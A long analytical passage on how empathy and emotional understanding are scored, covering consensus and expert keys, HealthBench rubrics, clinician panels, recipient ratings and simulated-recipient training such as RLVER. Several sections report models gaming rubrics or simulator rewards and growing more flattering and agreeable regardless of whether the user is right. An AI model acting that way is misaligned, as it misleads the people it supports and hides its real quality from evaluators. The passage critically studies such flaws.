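In 2008 the psychologists Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts published the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, which takes its correct answers from a theory of appraisal instead of from votes. Such theories hold that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, such as whether they wanted it, who or what caused it, and whether they can do anything about it.

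In a hypothetical test item, a colleague forgets to send Ana's slides, her presentation fails, and the test-taker has to say what Ana most likely feels. According to the theory, an unwanted event that someone else caused leads to anger, so "angry" is correct whether 90 or 10 per cent of people choose it. If Ana had forgotten the slides herself, the answer would be guilt. Unlike a vote, the theory gives a reason for each answer, which anyone who doubts the answer can examine.

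The risk is that the theory is wrong. Mayer and colleagues object that not everyone will accept the chosen theory as the best one, and that even good psychological theories fit the evidence imperfectly. If a theory gives the right emotion in nine situations out of ten, the answer key to a 40-item test based on it would contain about four errors. On those items, a person who judged the situation correctly would lose marks, while a psychology student who had memorised the theory would gain them, and so might a language model trained on the textbooks.

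Appraisal theory also covers only part of what a good reply needs. It can predict that someone whose sister left them out of a birthday dinner will feel hurt and angry, but it offers no guidance on whether a friend should question that person's explanation that same evening or wait.

### Experts who confer

Veridical scoring, the method behind the MSCEIT 2, is meant to keep the reasons behind answers without depending on one theory. A panel of eight psychologists working in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia marked the options, then discussed the items they disagreed on. Four of them met in person in Toronto.

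Discussion, unlike voting, lets one member persuade the other seven to reconsider an answer they are happy with, for example by citing a study that contradicts it or pointing out that test-takers could read the question in two ways. But the seven can also wear that member down, and nobody can tell from the finished key which happened.

After 523 people had taken the pilot version, the research team flagged eight items that seemed wrongly scored, unclear or badly worded, and the panel dropped six of them. The team cut 42 items after statistical checks showed that people's success on them had little to do with their success on the test as a whole.

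Such checks can catch a panel's mistakes. If people who do well on the rest of the test tend to get an item wrong, the key for that item may be wrong. But an item can also fail because it tests something that even good scorers haven't learned, and an expert key should be most useful on those items. Which expert judgements stay in the test therefore depends partly on the test-takers' answers.

The video items, in which people identify the emotion in a short clip, changed for a similar reason. They were too easy, so the researchers stopped giving half marks for answers that the panel of eight psychologists had judged partly right. The change may separate test-takers better, but it was not based on any new knowledge about the emotions in the clips.

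Dropping contested items is a more serious loss when a test judges a chatbot than when it only ranks people. The remaining items can still rank people, but a chatbot has to answer messages about situations on which experts disagree. The message about the sister is an example. The chatbot has to endorse the writer's view of her or hold back, and Chi and colleagues' two trained annotators agreed only moderately on how far a reply endorsed the writer's view.

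### Answer keys and rubrics for language models

For EQ-Bench, released in 2023, the expert was in effect the test's author. GPT-4 wrote short dialogues full of conflict, and the model under test rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. The ratings are then rescaled to add up to 10, and

score = 10 − (sum of the differences from the reference answer)

In one example, the reference answer for a harsh art critic is 1 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 4 for confident and 5 for dismissive. A model whose rescaled ratings are 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5 differs from the reference by 2, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the total difference from 10 gives a score of 6. Random answers score about zero on average.

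Paech admitted that relying on personal interpretation was a limitation, and defended it by pointing to the results. EQ-Bench scores had a 0.97 correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. That is good evidence that EQ-Bench tracks general ability, but it can't show that the critic's confidence should be rated 4 rather than 3. Paech expected that as models improved, differences in their scores would depend more on how they interpreted the dialogues. A model that read a dialogue better than Paech would then lose marks for it, just as it would under an answer key set by popular consensus. A later version, EQ-Bench 3, instead has an LLM judge assess role-played conversations.

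Open-ended replies can't be graded well against a fixed answer, so most expert standards for AI are now rubrics, which list things a reply should do or avoid and assign points to each. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example in medicine. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the points the reply earns divided by the total positive points available.

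A rubric for the message about the sister might give 5 points for acknowledging the hurt and 4 for asking what else suggests that she meant to humiliate the writer, and deduct 6 for stating her motive as a fact. The reply that calls her cruel and supports walking away would earn 5 − 6 = −1 out of 9, or −0.11. The reply that asks about her motives would earn 9 out of 9. A crowd that liked both replies for their warmth could not have produced that difference. But the difference depends on someone having decided that stating the sister's motive as a fact should lose more points than acknowledging the hurt earns.

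Physicians often disagree about whether a reply has met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts and found that physicians were split on 22.5 per cent of cases. They said yes 77 per cent of the time, so two physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would disagree on about 35 per cent of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that is not a demanding standard when physicians disagree this often.

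Differences between individual physicians, including how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and most of the rest was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed most often over whether a reply had sought enough context, and they were more likely to disagree when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded. Uncertainty about the medical facts themselves did not make disagreement more likely. Fuller conversations might therefore help a little, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

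HealthBench includes a smaller set of criteria that at least two physicians have validated, which is similar to dropping contested items. In results that OpenAI published for seven of its older models, scores ranged from 32.0 to 59.8 per cent on the full benchmark and from 82.6 to 92.8 per cent on the validated criteria. The validated criteria may also be simpler, but restricting the test to what physicians agree on evidently removes much of the difference between models' scores.

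Most of HealthBench doesn't concern emotional support. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) picks out the 610 conversations about mental health, only 19 of which mainly concern suicide or self-harm. The best of 20 models scored 0.627, and the top five were too close to rank. The newest model from each of three companies scored slightly below its predecessor. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 0.591, compared with 0.620 for Claude Opus 5. The newer models may have given worse replies, or good replies of a kind the rubrics don't credit. The scores don't show which because, as Flathers and colleagues warn, they measure adherence to a rubric, not whether a model is safe or effective.

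### Clinicians as graders

Experts can also grade the replies themselves. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52 per cent fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot.

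The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. How good this is depends on what share of the replies they thought undesirable. If they thought half were undesirable, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would lie between 0.42 and 0.54. If they thought a fifth were, chance agreement would be 68 per cent and kappa would lie between 0.09 and 0.28.

OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. For psychosis, mania and related conditions, the share of replies that complied with its guidelines rose from 27 per cent with the previous GPT-5 to 92 per cent with the update. The guidelines describe ideal and undesired behaviour in detail, and outside experts had reviewed them. But OpenAI uses them to train and test the model, so a high score partly reflects how well the model has learned the guidelines. The clinicians' verdicts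 are better evidence that the replies improved, though the clinicians used a different baseline model.

### Guidelines turned into tests

Moore and colleagues took their standard from published documents instead of a panel's opinions. They identified 17 features of good care in ten guides and manuals for therapists, issued or recommended by bodies such as the American Psychological Association and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. They wrote ten messages, two each for delusions, hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each message had one yes-or-no question for scoring the reply. In one message, the writer has just lost a job and asks about tall bridges, and an appropriate reply doesn't name any.

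GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80 per cent of the time, even with instructions that summarised the guidance, compared with 93 per cent for sixteen human therapists. On delusions, GPT-4o's rate was only about 45 per cent. A handful of commercial therapy chatbots averaged about 50 per cent overall, although Moore and colleagues could test each with only ten messages. These models are now old, so the method matters more than the scores.

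Writing the scoring questions took clinical knowledge, but they were narrow enough that almost anyone could answer them. When a mental health practitioner and a computer scientist classified 100 replies to check GPT-4o's work as a judge, agreement reached a kappa of 0.96. A developer with such questions may not need a clinician to read every reply.

Narrow questions also leave a lot out. A reply that told the deluded writer only "You are alive" would pass. The manuals mostly describe forms of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that other traditions may be missing. They did not intend the messages as a benchmark, arguing that therapy is not a multiple-choice test.

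### When experts disagree

Panels vary widely in how well their members agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale, after spending 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences. The paper measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It was 0.20 for empathy and 0.09 for boundaries, meaning how clearly the reply states what an AI can't do. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

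Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different priorities. The most lenient asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. The third stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI. Few did, so this psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 for boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply 4 for boundaries, the third nearly always gave it 2, and the average of 3 matched neither psychiatrist's judgment.

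These figures exaggerate the problem for some purposes. If one psychiatrist is stricter than another, the intraclass correlation falls, but both may still rank two chatbots in the same order. The correlation also falls when most replies are similar in quality, because there is less real variation to detect. But a rater who gives almost everything a 2 is little help in ranking chatbots, and differences in strictness matter a great deal if the scores are used to decide whether a product is safe to release.

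Other panels did much better with more structured questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two experts classified 94 items from conversations with chatbots. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and trainees rate 151 simulated conversations using a rubric with 47 components.

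| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight broad qualities, from 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Safety, using a 30-item form | Krippendorff's alpha 0.77 |
| *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* | Which of seven categories applied | Kappa 0.79 |
| *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* | Crisis resources | Kappa 0.59 |
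| Vowels and colleagues | All scored rubric items | Raw agreement 89.4% |
| Vowels and colleagues | How severe the suicide risk was | Raw agreement 65.7% |

Krippendorff's alpha and kappa both correct for chance, but the measures are not interchangeable, and the raw percentages would be lower after correction. Even so, it is fairly clear that experts agree when somebody has broken the judgement into specific questions, and agree much less when they have to weigh things up, as in deciding how serious a suicide risk is.

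Experts may agree partly because they were trained to. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which also employed the researchers. The clinicians trained together and received feedback during the study. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of pushing experts further towards agreement, because long discussion can produce a false consensus in which experts conform to the group. The same doubt applies to the panel behind the MSCEIT 2. Sometimes, however, a team only needs a consistent rule. For example, whether a chatbot must keep repeating that it is an AI is a policy question, which a team can settle for scoring purposes without anyone changing their mind.

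High agreement with a panel can also make an LLM judge look better than it is, because matching a consensus is easier than matching an individual. In Vowels and colleagues' study, the judge matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2 per cent of the time, 4.9 percentage points above the rate at which the clinicians matched one another. Suppose that on yes-or-no items three clinicians and a judge are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently. Two clinicians will agree on 82 per cent of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The majority of the three will be right 97.2 per cent of the time, and the judge will agree with it on about 88 per cent of items. The judge's agreement rate is about six points higher than the clinicians', although the judge is no more accurate than any of them.

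### Professional caution and learned formulas

Clinicians bring their professional habits to the rubrics they write. A clinician who fails to refer a suicidal patient may be sued or lose their licence, but this rarely happens over an unnecessary referral. Their standards are therefore likely to favour warnings and referrals, which is worse for people who wanted to talk. Jafari and colleagues point out that this most harms people with little access to professional help, since a referral may not get them any.

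The better rubrics also try to penalise excess. On Bentley and colleagues' form, a chatbot loses marks for needless safety questions, repetitive or robotic language, and giving someone too many resources. The form also treats validation as something a reply can overdo, with the worst rating for validation that could reinforce harm. Crowd raters asked which reply is more supportive would have no particular reason to look for that. But a chatbot also loses marks if it never mentions being an AI, which may matter more to professionals than to someone who already knows they are talking to one.

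A model can also learn to score well on a rubric without becoming better at support. The Decoder reports that doctors who wrote HealthBench replies without help from AI scored below the models. The doctors may have written worse replies. They may also have written short ones, as busy doctors do, and a short reply has fewer chances to meet a long list of criteria.

Vowels and colleagues found that the easiest parts of their rubric no longer distinguish the leading models. Across 125 versions and settings of 33 models, the average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100, and scores for supportive conversation were also consistently high. Scores for exploring risk, or asking the questions needed to understand how much danger someone is in, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Supportive phrases are easy to learn and fit almost any conversation, whereas a useful question about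 risk depends on what the person has just said. Vowels and colleagues keep their scenarios and scoring examples secret to stop developers from training models on the test. Outsiders therefore have to trust part of a standard made by an interested party, since some of the team work or have worked at Kivira Health.

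## The case for asking the person who was helped

One view is that the person who shared the problem and received the reply should decide whether it was empathic, because the reply was meant for them and no crowd or panel can feel understood on their behalf. If someone left out of a birthday dinner finds a reply cold, it has failed to comfort them, even if a hundred crowd raters and a panel of counsellors admire it.

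Psychologists were using such first-hand reports long before chatbots, though at first to check guesses about people's feelings and not to judge replies.

### Checking guesses against the person's own report

Mayer and Geher (1996), in *Emotional intelligence and the identification of emotion*, asked 321 people to read what others had written and guess what the writers, or targets, had felt. They scored the guesses by agreement with the group's consensus and by agreement with the targets. People who did well by these standards also scored higher on empathy scales, reported higher SAT scores, and were less defensive about emotions. Both standards therefore seemed to measure some real ability, so the results gave no strong reason to prefer either one. The MEIS later included a version of target scoring, in which the people whose faces appeared in the test reported how they had felt.

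The psychologist William Ickes developed the same idea into a method for studying live interaction. It measures empathic accuracy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes as the ability to infer exactly what someone else is thinking and feeling. In a typical experiment, a camera films two people talking in a waiting room. Each person then watches the recording, which stops at certain points. At each stop, they write down what they were thinking or feeling. They also guess what the other person was thinking or feeling. Independent raters use a three-point scale to rate how closely each guess matches the other person's report.

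Suppose a woman reports, "I was annoyed that he kept looking at his phone." The guess "she was irritated that I wasn't listening" might score 2 points, "she was in a bad mood" 1 point, and "she was hoping we'd meet again" none. A man who scores 11 of the 20 possible points over ten stops has an accuracy of 55 per cent. The method still needs outside raters, but they only judge how closely each guess matches the woman's own account of what she felt.

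### Why the test's designers gave it up

Mayer and colleagues now call target scoring a discarded approach because many test questions have no target and some targets react in unusual ways. Suppose a man reports feeling mostly relief after his dog dies, because the dog had been in pain for months, but the test item doesn't mention the illness. A test-taker who reasons well and answers "sadness" gets no credit, while someone who understands people badly might pick "relief" by luck.

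Both reasons carry less weight when a reply is being scored, because a reply is meant for a particular person and has to suit that person's reaction, even an unusual one. A reply that consoles the man for a grief he doesn't feel has failed him, even if it would suit most dog owners. Luck still plays a part, since a chatbot can't respond to something he hasn't mentioned, but unlike a test-taker, it can ask him about it.

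Each reply has only one recipient, so researchers can't average out an overly generous or harsh rating of it. The recipient also can't compare two replies fairly, because reading the first may change how they feel before they read the second. Researchers address this by randomly assigning different kinds of reply to several hundred recipients and comparing the average ratings.

### Feeling heard by a chatbot

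Yin, Jia and Wakslak ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). About 500 people described a complicated situation they were dealing with and rated how strongly they felt each of six emotions, from 1 to 7. Each then received a reply written by either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat, with the lengths kept similar. The researchers told each recipient that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat, which was false for some of them. The two real authors and two labels made four groups, so the researchers could separate the effect of the words from that of the label.

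The score for feeling heard is the average of six ratings in which recipients judged how much the reply made them feel, such as understood, validated or cared for. They also rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, how well the responder had understood them, and how connected they felt to the responder. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course, reproduces the averages from the public data on 455 recipients.

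| Rating, from 1 to 7 | AI wrote it | A person wrote it | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| Responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| Connection to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

People felt 0.57 points more heard when Bing Chat wrote the reply, and 0.68 points less heard when the reply was labelled as AI. The label had practically the same effect whoever had written the reply, so the two effects can be added. An honestly labelled AI reply should therefore score 0.11 points below an honestly labelled human reply, a difference too small for a study of this size to detect. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) likewise note that recipients felt equally heard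 in the two honestly labelled groups.

The human repliers were other participants, not counsellors or friends. They gave more practical advice than Bing Chat and talked more about their own experiences, while Bing Chat mostly offered emotional support. The result may reflect how strangers reply when researchers ask them to be understanding as much as what the model can do.

The experiment also included target scoring in its original sense. The human repliers and Bing Chat guessed how strongly each recipient felt the six emotions, and the score was the average gap between the guesses and the recipient's own ratings. One recipient gave 2 for happiness, 7 for sadness, 5 for fear, 5 for anger, 4 for surprise and 3 for disgust. Bing Chat guessed 1, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 3. The six gaps add up to 5, so the average is 0.83. Bing Chat's guesses were generally more accurate than people's. Flattery can't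 improve this score, because the recipients rated their emotions before they read any reply. But the score only tests whether the replier perceived the emotions, and someone who perceives them perfectly can still give bad advice.

### What an AI label changes

Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, tested the effect of labeling a reply as human or AI. In nine studies with 6,282 people, AI wrote all the replies to participants' emotional situations, and only the stated author varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them, and they also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The pattern held across different models, reply lengths and delays.

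Some participants suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped write a supposedly human reply, and they too rated it lower. This evidence is weaker because the suspicion wasn't randomly assigned. A reply that struck someone as wooden could have caused both the suspicion and the lower rating.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, treats both the label penalty and the higher ratings that AI-written text tends to receive as established findings. The penalty was about half a standard deviation for feeling heard in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and about a quarter of a standard deviation for the empathy of medical advice in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. In the latter study, advice credited to a human working with AI did no better than advice credited to AI alone. The label didn't affect how comprehensible people found the advice, so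 they weren't simply rating everything lower.

The table gives some reason to think that the AI label changes the empathy as well as the judgement of it, even though the words are identical. The label lowered ratings of accuracy by about 0.3 points, which looks like bias, because whether a reply accurately summarises what someone said depends only on the words. But it lowered ratings of connection by more than 0.9 points, and a general prejudice against AI doesn't obviously explain why that penalty should be so much larger. Connection depends on who is replying, so a recipient who feels less connected to Bing Chat than to a person may be responding to a real difference.

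The psychologist Anat Perry's explanation, summarised in the blog post *why your brain doesnt trust robot hugs* (2026), is that people learn from empathy where they stand with someone. Someone who receives the message "I've been thinking about you all day" learns something about the relationship if a friend wrote it, but not if a chatbot did. This fits another of Rubin and colleagues' findings, that the penalty came mainly from replies that stressed sharing the person's emotions and caring about them.

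Whether the label changes a reply's empathy depends on whether "empathy" means a quality of the words or an effect on the recipient. The label can't change the words, but it probably does change the effect, since people's reported emotions changed as well as their ratings of the reply. That evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who dislikes the idea of comfort from a machine may be reluctant to admit that it worked.

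The AI label may not matter much when chatbots are compared with each other, because if it lowers all their scores by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. Honest labels seem the right choice when a chatbot is compared with a person, because users normally know which one they are talking to. Studies of single replies may also miss part of the label's effect. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people wrote longer answers to a chatbot they had been told was human and found the conversation more comforting. A label can evidently change what the recipient says, and therefore how much information the replier has to respond to.

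### Choosing one source and preferring the other

Recipients' choices don't always match their ratings. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies in which people chose whether a human or an AI would reply, and the labels were always true. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died, so they were somewhere between crowd raters and real recipients.

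In the fourth study, 148 people each described six experiences from their own lives and said whether they wanted a person or an AI to respond to each. They chose a person 58 per cent of the time. For each participant, the researchers then picked one experience for which they had wanted a person and one for which they had wanted an AI, where both existed, and obtained replies from a stranger recruited online and from GPT-4o. Participants rated the AI replies 0.26 points higher on seven-point scales, both for empathy and for how heard they felt.

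The two replies answered different experiences, and the participants chose which experience to send to each source, which weakens the comparison. If they saved the most painful experiences for a person, the human repliers had the harder job. The quality of the human replies also matters. In the second study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the AI replies led by more than 0.8 points. In the third, where they came from trained crisis responders and other people whose replies had been rated highly, the lead was only about 0.2.

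The recipients' word is hard to treat as final, because they wanted a person before they read the replies but preferred the AI's reply afterwards. The later preference is better informed, but the earlier one may express a wish for another person's attention, which no rating of the words would capture. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered immediately.

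Participants in all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had. The more effort they saw in a reply, the more heard they felt. Recipients are the best authority on whether they felt heard, but not on how much effort went into a reply, and feeling heard seems to depend partly on what they believe about that effort. Some participants may have taken the question about effort to mean how much effort a person would have needed to write the reply.

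### Simulated recipients

Developers can't ask thousands of distressed people to try every new version of a model. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent therefore use a language model to play the recipient, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. A model first writes a character with a personality, a history, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. It also writes rules for how the character will react to different kinds of reply. The character then starts talking to the chatbot under test. After each reply, the model playing the character works through questions about how the reply would affect the character's mood, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message. The final emotion score is the chatbot's score for the conversation.

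Suppose the character has spent three weekends caring for a sick parent and secretly wants someone to notice how tired she is. "Have you thought about making a rota?" might lower the score from 40 to 30, while "Three weekends in a row, no wonder you're worn out" might raise it to 55. A judge who saw only the text might have liked the rota suggestion. The hidden intention gives the test some of the benefit of target scoring, because the best reply depends on what this particular character wants.

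Across 100 scenarios, 18 models' average scores from simulated recipients ranged from 19.1 to 79.9. The resulting ranking differed from that of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. GPT-4.1 ranked second with the simulated recipients but ninth on Arena.

The evidence that the scores match real feelings is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the scores and ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how understood and accepted a client feels. But the ratings came from DeepSeek-V3, not from clients. The same model played the characters, wrote their private thoughts, and rated those thoughts on the questionnaire, so the correlation shows that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself. Using other models to play the characters gave similar rankings, but those models may share DeepSeek-V3's assumptions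 about people.

In the one check against human judgement, four people read 100 excerpts and said whether the character's emotion score should rise or fall, and the simulation agreed with the majority 90 per cent of the time. These four were onlookers guessing how someone else would feel, so the method has the form of target scoring, but its main human support is a small popular consensus. Real recipients sometimes react in ways that surprise everyone, which is one of the main reasons for asking them, whereas a simulated recipient reacts as a model predicts such a person would.

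Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these scores in *RLVER*. The reward for each conversation was the final emotion score divided by 100. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on the test, close to the best commercial models of the time, and lost very little of its ability in mathematics. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent.

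The Tencent team calls the reward verifiable because the simulator derives it from the character's profile and the conversation in explicit steps. Anyone can inspect those steps, but inspecting them doesn't verify that a real person would have felt better. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the characters in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

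The training also made praise more common and, in the best version, made what the team call deep empathy about eight times as common, while advice remained rare. Deep empathy here includes working out what the user hasn't said, but also talking about oneself in a way that supports the user's view. The model's instructions were to improve a friend's mood or grow closer to the friend, and nothing in the reward depended on whether the friend's view was right, which raises the same worry as training on real users' approval.

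A stricter simulator, one possible remedy, produced a worse model when the team tried it. This simulator was more reserved and accepted fewer of the model's attempts to help. The model trained with it scored 66.4 on the standard test and also did worse on a harder version. The team suggests that a weak model learns little from a character that rarely responds well. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on characters who are fairly easy to please.

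### Feeling understood by a harmful reply

The main objection to this approach is that a person can feel understood by a reply that harms them. In Yin and colleagues' data, one of Bing Chat's replies to someone worn out by a cousin's problems praised them for trying to help and said the cousin needed to take some responsibility. Bing Chat had only one side of the story. The reply was reasonable if the cousin was lazy, but if the cousin was seriously depressed, it could have made the recipient feel heard while encouraging them to abandon someone who needed help. The recipient's rating would look the same in both cases.

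The problem is worse when the person's judgement is impaired. In Moore and colleagues' test message, the writer claims to be dead, and someone who believed that might feel best understood by a chatbot that agrees.

Defenders of the recipient's standard have a good answer to much of this. Researchers can keep the recipient as the judge but ask about more than how a reply felt, and ask again once the recipient has seen more of the consequences. The person who wrote about the birthday dinner could say that evening whether the reply was comforting. A month later, they could say whether they had spoken to their sister, whether the reply had made them consider anything they had missed, and whether they would want a friend in the same position to receive it. By then, someone who loved the reply at first might wish it had been less sure about the sister's motives.

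The experiments on feeling heard don't test this answer, because Yin et al. and Wenger et al. collected their ratings just after people had read the replies. Later reports would also have faults. Someone who has cut off a sister has a motive to believe it was right, and may have taken the argument for it from the reply. Recipients also can't know how things would have gone with a different reply. Finding that out takes a trial that compares groups. The people a reply has harmed most may also be the least likely to answer a questionnaire a month later.

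## Does agreement make an answer correct?

Popular keys and expert panels both rely on people agreeing about an answer. Their agreement might make the answer correct, just as speakers' agreement gives a word its meaning. Or it might only be a sign that the answer is correct, in which case everyone could agree and still be wrong. Psychologists were arguing about this long before anyone scored chatbots, starting with a test whose popular and expert keys did not match.

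### The exchange of 2001

Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews gave the MEIS to 704 people and scored every answer sheet twice, once with the consensus key and once with the expert key. From each set of scores they extracted a general factor, a single number for how well a person did across the whole test. If the keys measured the same skill, the same people should have scored highest both times. But the two general factors correlated only 0.26, so either one accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. The researchers thought this was perhaps the test's worst statistical problem, and that "one or the other scoring method should be discarded".

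Mayer and colleagues replied that the correlation of 0.26 understated how well the two scoring keys agreed. In the same data, ordinary test scores under the two keys correlated 0.48, and the lower figure apparently came from converting those scores into factors. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.78 for three of the four areas of emotional intelligence, but the correlation for the fourth, perceiving emotions, was only 0.02, which lowered the overall figure.

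They also explained that the expert key had been a first attempt. Two of the test's authors had written down the answers they thought best, and two people answering a long test will make some odd choices. For the MSCEIT, Mayer and colleagues had asked 21 emotion researchers instead. When they scored more than 2,000 people with both the expert key and the consensus key, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

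This answered the complaint about the numbers, but Mayer and colleagues accepted that it didn't settle whether the questions had correct answers. It did simplify the problem, because if experts and the public give the same answers, there is only one consensus to explain.

They then argued that ordinary intelligence tests depend on human agreement more than people realise. Some tasks on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, such as repeating a string of digits, have one plain answer. Others, such as defining a word, have many acceptable answers. For the test's third edition, two members of the development team independently sorted people's responses into groups and resolved their differences. The team then decided whether each group deserved 0, 1 or 2 points. A panel could presumably decide what counts as a good reading of a face in the same way.

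I think this comparison supports panels better than it supports polls.

The Wechsler team awarded points for accuracy and used agreement to catch one another's mistakes. If someone had shown them that a definition was wrong, they would have had a reason to change its score. With a scoring key based on popular consensus, showing that an answer is wrong doesn't affect its score, because it doesn't change how many people chose it.

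The critics' rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, accepted that the keys now agreed more closely. Besides the neglect of group differences, it objected that the tests separated emotional knowledge too sharply from other knowledge and that nobody had specified what emotional intelligence helps people do. It also warned that the tests might confuse competence with learned skills and culture. For example, someone from a family that never discusses grief might give a low rating to asking a widow how she feels, and lose marks because of their upbringing. None of these objections depends on the two keys disagreeing, so a correlation of 0.98 doesn't answer them.

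### Maul's dilemma

In 2012 Andrew Maul, a specialist in psychological measurement, reviewed the evidence for the MSCEIT and posed what amounts to a dilemma for anyone who scores by consensus. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People's scores should differ because their emotional skill differs.
2. A consensus key gives people credit for matching the popular answer.
3. The scores therefore reflect skill only if the popular answer is usually the correct one.
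4. Popularity would guarantee this if it made answers correct, but emotions are not simply whatever people agree they are.
5. If popularity doesn't make answers correct, it is at best evidence of which ones are. Evidence can mislead, so the test's designers have to show that this evidence doesn't.

Maul concluded that they had not shown it.

The fourth step is easier to judge next to a case where popularity clearly does make answers correct. Legree and colleagues imagine someone writing a vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster compiled his dictionary. The tester has to decide what "hickory" means and whether "a place for flowers" is an acceptable definition of "bed". Professors at Oxford and Cambridge would have been poor judges, since they would probably have resisted Webster's "skunk" and "center". A survey of ordinary colonists would have worked better.

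Maul agrees about the vocabulary test but denies that emotions work the same way. If all the colonists used "hickory" for a certain kind of tree, that was what the word meant, and no botanist could have proved them wrong. But a botanist could have discovered that a particular tree the whole village called a hickory was really a walnut. Likewise, agreement among English speakers determines what "jealous" means but not whether a particular man is jealous.

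Some MSCEIT items do resemble the vocabulary test. For example, the question of which feeling combines acceptance, joy and warmth is largely about the meanings of words. Another 30 items are about emotions in pictures, including landscapes and abstract art. A landscape has no feelings, so it may be gloomy only in the sense that most people find it gloomy. Popularity can make an answer correct here, but it is hard to see why the few people who find the landscape cheerful should count as less intelligent.

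Faces are more difficult, because the MSCEIT asks how much of an emotion a face expresses. An actor can express grief without feeling any, and the audience is a good judge of whether the performance worked. The popular answer is correct by definition if "expresses" means "conveys to most people", but it can be wrong if the word means "reveals what the person feels". Mayer and colleagues seem to need the second meaning, which allows for error, since they define emotional intelligence partly as accuracy in perceiving emotions.

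### The camera smile

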